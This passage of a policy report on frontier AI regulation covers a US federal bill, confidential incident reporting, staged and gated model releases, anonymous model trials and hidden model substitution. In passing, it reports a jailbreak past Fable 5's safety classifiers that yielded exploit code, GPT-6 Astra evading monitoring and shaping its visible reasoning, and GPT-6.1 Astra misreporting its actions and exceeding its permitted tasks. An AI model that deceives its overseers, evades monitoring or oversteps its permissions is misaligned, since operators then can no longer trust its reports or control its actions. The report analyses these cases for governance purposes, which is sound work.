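Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organisations would have more power, because they would also judge whether the framework was good enough. At least every six months, each would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. If one concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

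The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If a federal or state official thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it, which no state law provides for. But the bill exempts the assessments and supporting material from freedom of information requests, so a journalist could not use one to challenge a redaction.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million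 per violation per day. No other federal power could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though export controls imposed for other reasons would presumably survive.

In return, the July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, the nonprofit AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted the state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. The wait could be long, because the duty to publish a framework would begin at least a year after enactment, and the duty to hire a verification organisation at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one.

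By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws less strict than the bill and would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) dates her outline to 19 November and also reports that it would let more protective state laws stand.

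The rewrite could undo much of the exception for confidential deployments. A California rule that requires a public report on every deployment is arguably more protective than a federal rule that allows secrecy. If the California rule survived, a developer covered by SB 53 would still have to publish its reports.

The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a combined AI package in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but with a Republican president, the scope and timing of any law are uncertain (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

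### Arguments about confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting expect it to make companies more candid. A developer that knows its incident report will appear in the newspapers and then in a lawsuit has good reason to let lawyers draft it and leave out anything doubtful. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

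Although Model Reports are kept from the public, the AI Office both reads them and investigates the companies that write them, so a signatory that describes a failure frankly may be giving evidence against itself. American aviation deals with this problem by separating the two jobs. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes violations, limits the penalties for those who file them. In California, Cal OES collects the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law, but SB 53 does not guarantee leniency for developers that report.

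Security is a better reason for secrecy. An incident report may describe a flaw that others can still exploit, or the prompt that got past a model's safeguards. Publishing the report before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers. This argument is much weaker after the fix, so it supports delaying publication more than keeping the report secret permanently.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot check the regulator. If Cal OES received an alarming report and did nothing, the public would see at most one more incident in a yearly total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public must take a good deal of the White House framework on faith, because an administration that promotes the American AI industry also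 decides, by a classified method, which of the industry's products need examining. Officials could use that secrecy to treat one company leniently or to put pressure on another.

Legislators can act as a partial check. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the Legislature, and Democrats in Congress have signalled they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Regulators could also publish the date and type of each report immediately, name the company unless security required secrecy, and release the details once the problem was fixed. California has chosen to publish anonymised totals instead. With so few frontier developers, readers would learn very little from a total of one or two incidents, and a total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong or that nothing met the legal definition of an incident.

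## Staged and restricted releases

A developer that worries about what a new model can do may sell it to only a few customers, either at first or permanently. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, adding users or giving existing users more of the model's abilities. In a restricted release, the developer chooses or vets the customers. The two often overlap, since the first step of a staged release usually goes to chosen customers. However, a staged release is supposed to end in general sale, which a restricted release may never reach.

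### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman worked on OpenAI's first staged release in 2019 and later joined the AI company Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put the options on a scale of six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model and outsiders may not know it exists
- staged, where the developer releases the model gradually over a planned period
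- hosted, where people use the model through the developer's own website or app
- API access, where customers' software sends requests to the model
- downloadable, where outsiders can copy the weights
- fully open, where they can also get the training data, the code and everything else

A model with open weights is on the fifth level. Staged release doesn't fit well in the list because it describes how access to a model changes over time, while the other five levels describe access on a given day. A model can pass through several of those levels during a staged release.

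Solaiman treats restricting access, which she calls gating, as a choice separate from the form of release. A developer can open a hosted, API or downloadable model to everyone or only to approved users. Gating works much better when the developer hosts the model than when users download it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer, though it can't tell whether an approved user is sharing a password or a screen.

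### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. The company had trained four versions but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

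During those nine months, OpenAI let four research groups study the model under legal agreements. Cornell University, for example, tested how easily the model's text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists might use it. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discussing misuse, mostly while the press was covering GPT-2, but found no large-scale misuse and very few explicit plans. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, admitted they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

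This result is hard to attribute to the delay. Forum activity may have stayed low because OpenAI held back the best version, or because the model was never much use to criminals. The report came out alongside the full model, too early for a comparison of misuse before and after the full release.

Critics doubted that withholding the full GPT-2 model achieved much, and two independent replications by students gave them some evidence. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since it had already described the method and released a smaller version.

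In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let vetted customers use the model through an API. At first they could only send text and read the reply. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI could log what customers did, limit how much they used the model and shut out anyone who broke the rules. It could also charge for access. But researchers could no longer examine the weights. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, had to run its testing software through the API to work out how large the versions on sale were. In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, large companies kept closing or limiting access to their most powerful language models after GPT-2.

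### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos through a leak in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, after its staff had used it for weeks, but declined to put it on general sale. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, InfoQ's report (2026), called this unusual. According to the software company WaveSpeed, Anthropic did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" but eventually wanted customers to have models of the same class.

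Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the risk of hacking. A model that understands complex software well enough to repair it can also find ways to break into it. Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Through the scheme of the same name, the company gave the model to organisations that could use it to find such flaws in their own products. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

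Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or $2 million each if about 50 participants shared them equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not commercially available, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted. SB 53 probably required some report, since the partners were using the model to secure their own products rather than to evaluate it, though a few sentences would have been enough. Readers had no way to test the card's claims, because only the participants and Anthropic's chosen testers could use the model. When a model is on general sale, a sceptical researcher can buy access and repeat some of the experiments.

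The restriction limited who could use the model, but its existence was public. Microsoft listed it in its public catalogue as *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), though hardly any customers could buy it. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

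### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling most of the same abilities to the general public. It released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was sold to the public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Fable as limiting its users "in an unprecedented way".

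The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and intervene when a user seems to be asking for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin," someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model, so the classifiers often blocked honest programmers' requests.

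Fable's classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so if Anthropic relaxed the classifiers, the public could do more with Fable even though the model itself had not changed. SB 53 does not settle whether that would be a substantial modification, a disclosure question that single-product releases did not raise.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone.

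Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that day, said the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

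Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. It argued that officials should not recall a commercial product over so narrow a flaw, and that the same standard would block the release of almost every new model from any company. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases if the process was set out in statute, transparent and based on technical facts.

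Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. Its first statement mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities", and the exploit code appeared later, in its 30 June account. Still, the claim about weaker models is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report and an API account could test it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

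Some vetted US organisations could regain access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version with fewer safeguards, before ordinary subscribers could use the safer version. The government approved Mythos 5 for these organisations on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and foreign partners.

The dispute also showed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to help draft the standard.

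### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

On 1 September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November.

By then Anthropic had changed how customers get access to Mythos. In April it had assembled its own list of partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through two verification programmes. Enterprise customers outside those programmes can use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable's and about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

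Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and considered the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable blocks a request, an older, less capable Claude model answers it.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it sells to everyone under one name while reserving some functions for vetted users. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It had also discovered and used two zero-day flaws during a test meant to involve known flaws.

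OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days", as quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The short wait annoyed customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

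OpenAI meant the limit on hacking functions to last longer. At launch, users could ask Astra to review code for security but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could do more advanced work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of the model's release. The card's summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), included some unfavorable results. For example, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitoring when instructed to, and it could control what it revealed in its written reasoning better than its predecessor could. The online version of the card has a dated log of later changes, including an appendix on new AI agents added on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026). California's law does not expressly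 require such a log.

OpenAI uses the name Astra for two levels of access, so it can be unclear which one a published result describes. OpenAI's September charts of Astra's hacking ability showed the model with Daybreak Blue access. A customer who bought an ordinary subscription after reading them would have found the model much less likely to help with hacking.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to its own staff, trusted testers and members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders it serves. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation and approves the teams that may use the model, and partners may not resell or share their access. In July, Google had already restricted a more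 specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes software flaws, to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026).

In a CNBC interview quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, said Google limited the initial release to gain more confidence in the model and to get a tool trained for cyber defence to defenders as soon as possible. Under SB 53, the Fairwind partners' access was probably enough to make a transparency report due on 30 September, so Google could not have waited until general sale to publish it. Google had planned to wait until then to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

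Google widened access on 13 October. The notice by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, had the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but access was limited to developers who paid for the API and subscribers to Google's AI plans, which start at $20 a month in the US, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

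### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved Astra's successor, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

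Restricting the release would not have helped much here, as the other releases of 2026 show. OpenAI could have vetted customers to keep hackers away from a dangerous tool, but a model that misreports its own actions is a problem for honest customers too. No new release date was public by early December.

SB 53 gave the public no right to this information because, as far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI had received the model for use. The public learned of the test results because OpenAI chose to discuss them with the press. The company disclosed far less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about the version it sold.

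| Model | First outside users | Test for access | What the developer published | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Builds or maintains critical software; Anthropic's choice | 244-page system card | About 150 more organisations from June; never on general sale |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Fable: anyone. Mythos: a small group of Glasswing partners | Anthropic's vetting, for Mythos only | Joint system card | Both suspended on 12 June; Mythos approved for some US organisations on 26 June; Fable back on 1 July |
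| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Organisations in Daybreak Access | OpenAI's vetting | System card and safety overview | Promised to paying users within days; advanced hacking functions for testers first, then Daybreak Blue |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Fairwind members and trusted testers | Google's vetting of organisations and teams | Announcement with Google's own test scores | Paying developers and subscribers on 13 October |
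| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | None known | None | Comments to the press | Shelved on 28 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Fable: anyone. Mythos: verified security teams and life scientists | Application to a verification programme | Joint system card | Enterprise customers can use Mythos through Claude Security |

### What the delays achieved

The argument for giving defenders early access is that they need more time than attackers. Once a powerful hacking tool is on sale, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the software's maker has to find that flaw, write a fix and get it onto millions of machines. If both start on the same day, the attacker will probably finish first. OpenAI made this case in August, before Astra's release, writing that such models should help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

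The head starts were short, however. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 went on general sale, and Google's partners had Argon for 13 days before Google opened it to paying customers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Thirteen days is enough to find flaws and fix some urgent ones, but the period was probably more useful to Google as a trial of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's partners had a longer head start than the 63 days suggest, because Fable's classifiers still kept the most dangerous functions from the public after June.

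The best evidence that early access worked comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said his team had used successive Claude models all year and that each round "left fewer, subtler bugs to find", as one would expect if the earlier rounds had removed real weaknesses. But he added that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, which had come out only in September. Firefox was apparently getting safer against the old models, while new ones kept finding bugs the old ones had missed. Defenders would therefore need early access to every new model.

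Grinstead's testimony covers one well-staffed project, and he was praising a product that his team had helped to test. He didn't say how many bugs it found or how serious they were. Anthropic's claim of thousands of zero-days has a similar weakness, because it counts flaws the model found, while Glasswing was meant to get them fixed. A better measure would be how many flaws the partners had fixed by the time the public could buy a comparable model. A study could also check whether attackers later exploited any that remained unfixed.

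Restricted models may not stay ahead of ordinary ones for long. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known vulnerabilities several models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary model that Anthropic recommends for everyday tasks, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, more than the 78.3% found by Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a footnote to the November launch also rated Mythos 5.2 roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber tests.

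If an ordinary model is about as capable as the restricted one, the classifiers provide most of the protection and the list of approved customers provides little. Competition also reduces the protection gained by restricting customers. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic could not prevent this, just as OpenAI could not stop the students who copied GPT-2.

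### Who benefits and who decides

The main complaint about selective access is that it favours organisations that are already powerful. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for all kinds of programming, and its launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world. JPMorganChase could use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, while most other banks could not. Protecting the biggest firms first could lead some criminals to attack smaller ones instead. Solaiman warned in 2023 that gated access leaves critical decisions with the developer and so increases the concentration of power.

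A restricted release can also protect organizations without access to the model if those with access use it to fix shared software. When the Linux Foundation's members fix a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small banks. Anthropic also funded open-source security and later let any security team apply for access. Outsiders benefit much less from fixes to a company's private code, which help only the company and its customers.

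Selling one model under two names answers part of the complaint, because the small bank can use Fable for everything except the dangerous work. But it disadvantages honest security staff who haven't been verified, because their requests look much like attackers' requests. When a classifier blocks one of their questions, a less capable model answers it.

A second complaint is that a company with products to sell decides who gets protected first, and nobody can appeal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users instead. The board could choose people the developer would not have thought of. It would also protect auditors, who may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

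The nearest equivalent to a neutral board in 2026 is the US government, whose officials help select trusted partners under the June executive order. It is a poor substitute because its methods are classified and its June intervention restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations first, regardless of foreign partners' needs. A board would need expert members, and a slow decision could use up much of the head start, but it could at least publish its criteria.

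Outsiders also have trouble checking the claims that justify a restriction. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also promoting the model's abilities, so readers have reason to want proof. Independent testers provide some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's launch material also cited an unnamed security firm that credited Mythos with finding bugs every rival had missed.

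General sale exposes a model to far more scrutiny. Fable's safeguards had already survived thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations when a weakness was reported. Officials had acted on the report within three days of the model's release, and Anthropic had fixed the weakness by the end of the month. This supports selling a well-safeguarded version early, because more people will then look for gaps in its safeguards. The argument does not extend to Mythos, which has far fewer safeguards to test and where a mistake would be harder to contain.

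The choice of early users would be easier to judge if developers had to disclose it. Under SB 53, a transparency report should say if only vetted organisations may use a model, but it need not name them. In April, Anthropic named its launch partners but said only that there were about 40 other organisations. A newspaper revealed that Samsung and NATO were among the early users.

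## Unannounced releases and unnamed models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly but let very few people use it. Other companies let many people use a model without telling them what it is. A developer may put an unreleased model online under a code name to test it. A provider may alter a model, or send some requests to a different one, without changing the listed name. Some companies sell a product without telling customers whose model it uses.

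### Anonymous trials

The best-known place for anonymous trials is Arena, a website that compares chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026.

In late April 2024 a model labelled "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there. Its name suggested GPT-2, a five-year-old OpenAI model, but it impressed many of the people who tried it, according to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024). Sam Altman posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". The model disappeared the next day, and the day after that Altman told an audience at Harvard that it was not GPT-4.5. It soon returned under a slightly different name, and an error message then exposed details of OpenAI's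 platform, as Willison (2024) noted in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*. On 13 May OpenAI announced GPT-4o. William Fedus, an employee, confirmed the same day that the company had been testing a version of it on the site, according to Creative Collaboration's *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024).

A year later the practice spread to OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models through one API. On 3 April 2025 it offered all its users a free model called Quasar Alpha. *“Stealth” model* (2025) described it only as a prerelease from "one of the model labs". OpenRouter warned that it would log every prompt and reply for itself and the lab. *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified the model on 14 April as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI published its first safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after the official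 release and 41 days after OpenRouter's users began using it.

Chinese developers have since used the same method often. Xiaomi tested an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro as Hunter Alpha, and the Beijing company Z.ai tested GLM-5 as Pony Alpha. The largest trial began on 20 August 2026, when Z.ai listed a model called Ox Alpha. In six days it processed about 23 trillion tokens, roughly 2.3 times the volume of OpenRouter's next biggest launch, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). Users studied how it split text into tokens and argued over whether it came from Z.ai or Microsoft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers*. Someone also sent it a deliberately faulty request and got an error message that pointed to Z.ai, according to Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*. Z.ai acknowledged the model on 26 August,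 identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights.

Developers have respectable reasons for releasing models without names. People judge a model differently when they know who made it, and a blind trial removes that bias. Speculation about who made the model is also free publicity. Anonymity also lets a developer withdraw a disappointing model without admitting to having made it.

Users take on most of the risk, with no track record and usually no test results to go on. When OpenRouter listed another anonymous model, Union Alpha, on 16 September, it promised "frontier-level performance" but did not give benchmark scores, a parameter count or the developer's name, according to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. Programmers who try such a model on real work also send their code to a company they can't identify.

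### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer test several versions of an unreleased model on the site, each under its own made-up label. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on a version, privately gives the developer the results and takes the model down. The developer also receives users' conversations. At least a fifth of the contests must be between public models, so up to four-fifths can include an unannounced model.

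*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that large developers were using these tests to inflate their rankings. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, the paper traced 27 unreleased versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic laboratories. Including the versions on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

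The objection is that every score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote, so a developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score is partly selecting for luck. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of one model, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level.

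Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also ran simulations but described the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

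Arena replied that the simulation's numbers depended on a spread of ability that the researchers had chosen. It calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

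The overlapping margins don't answer the objection, since random error is exactly what a developer exploits by choosing the best of many scores. Arena is right that this advantage fades, because the later votes are not selected. It now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. (Many of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, as they acknowledged.)

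Differences that don't come from luck won't fade. A developer can use the private tests to find the version that voters like most, which may not be the most accurate version or the one it sells. In April 2025 the leaderboard included an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had customised to please human judges. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Developers that want an early score must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

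Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that never went on sale, and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena still does not publish private results, so the public sees how the winning version did but not how many others the developer tried first.

### Whether an anonymous trial needs a public report

A developer can't publish SB 53's transparency report and stay anonymous, because the report must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. An anonymous trial of a frontier model therefore complies with the Act only if the trial isn't a deployment. To establish that, the developer has to show that it gave outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

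That is a good argument for a trial on Arena, where visitors come to compare models and their votes are the evaluation, but it is weaker for one on OpenRouter. Z.ai said it had used the Ox Alpha trial to collect feedback, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. But OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing recommended the model for "production workloads", and its users were mostly doing ordinary work. If a frontier developer offered a new model free to everyone for a week on those terms, a court that had to read the Act liberally could well call it a release.

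SB 53 almost certainly did not cover Ox Alpha itself, because training the model took too little computation. Ox Alpha uses 18 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 1.8 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13, or about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly a thirtieth of the Californian threshold.

The same figure is well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If Europeans could use Ox Alpha, Z.ai probably placed it on the market on 20 August, even though the trial was free, and so would have had to publish a summary of its training data that day. The Commission's template for the summary starts with the provider's name, so on this reading a fully anonymous trial open to Europeans breaks the AI Act even when the model is modest in size. Arena could be treated differently, because entering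 a model in a contest is less obviously a way of supplying it commercially.

Consumer-protection law adds little to the rules on disclosing who made a model. American and European law both forbid businesses to mislead consumers about things that would affect their decisions, but users of an anonymous model know that they haven't been told who made it.

Regulators can act against a false promise about customers' data whether or not any AI law applies. In its listing for Ox Alpha, OpenRouter told users that the provider kept their prompts and the replies but did not train on them. Politis found that OpenCode, a programming tool that offered the same model, told its users the provider kept nothing. Unless Z.ai treated the two groups differently, one of those statements was false. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated in September, lets anonymous providers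 collect what users send for training and requires each listing to indicate whether the provider intends to do so.

### Changes behind the same name

Most large providers sell each model under two kinds of name, so that customers who build software on it can keep a version that doesn't change. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, might offer "heron-2", which always points to the newest version, and "heron-2-2027-03-01", which points to the version from that date. Larkfield promises not to change the dated version, and customers can pin it by using the dated name in their requests. When Larkfield wants to retire that version, it publishes a deprecation notice with an end date, and customers use the time until then to test a replacement.

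After the end date, requests to the old name should return an error. OpenRouter did this when it ended the Quasar Alpha trial, rather than redirect requests to GPT-4.1 and charge users money they hadn't agreed to spend. An error inconveniences customers but alerts them to the change, which they might never notice if their requests were redirected.

Customers who pin a model version have to trust the provider to keep it fixed, and pinning usually covers only the weights. The provider can still change the hidden instructions it adds to each request or the classifiers that screen requests. It may also quantize the model, which means storing the weights less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. People who use a chat app usually can't pin a version.

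Some unannounced changes are accidental. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs, one of which sent requests to servers configured for a different version of the service. In the worst hour, that bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Others are deliberate but only partly announced. Later that September, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that a different model was answering some of their more emotional messages. OpenAI had written weeks earlier that it would start routing sensitive conversations to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models message by message, and said that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Users who didn't ask would not have known which replies were affected.

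Resellers have a stronger motive for swapping models, because they can charge for an expensive model, run a cheap one and keep the difference. The customer may never deal with the company whose name is on the product.

### How outsiders detect a substitution

An outsider can't inspect the model behind an API but can study its outputs. If a tester asks a model the same question many times, with its usual randomness switched on, some answers will come up more often than others, and a different model will usually produce a different pattern. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy, which is a version of the model that the tester trusts, and compares the answers.

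Suppose a tester asks each of them 100 times to pick a number from 1 to 10:

| | Answered 7 | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 70 | 30 |
| API | 52 | 48 |

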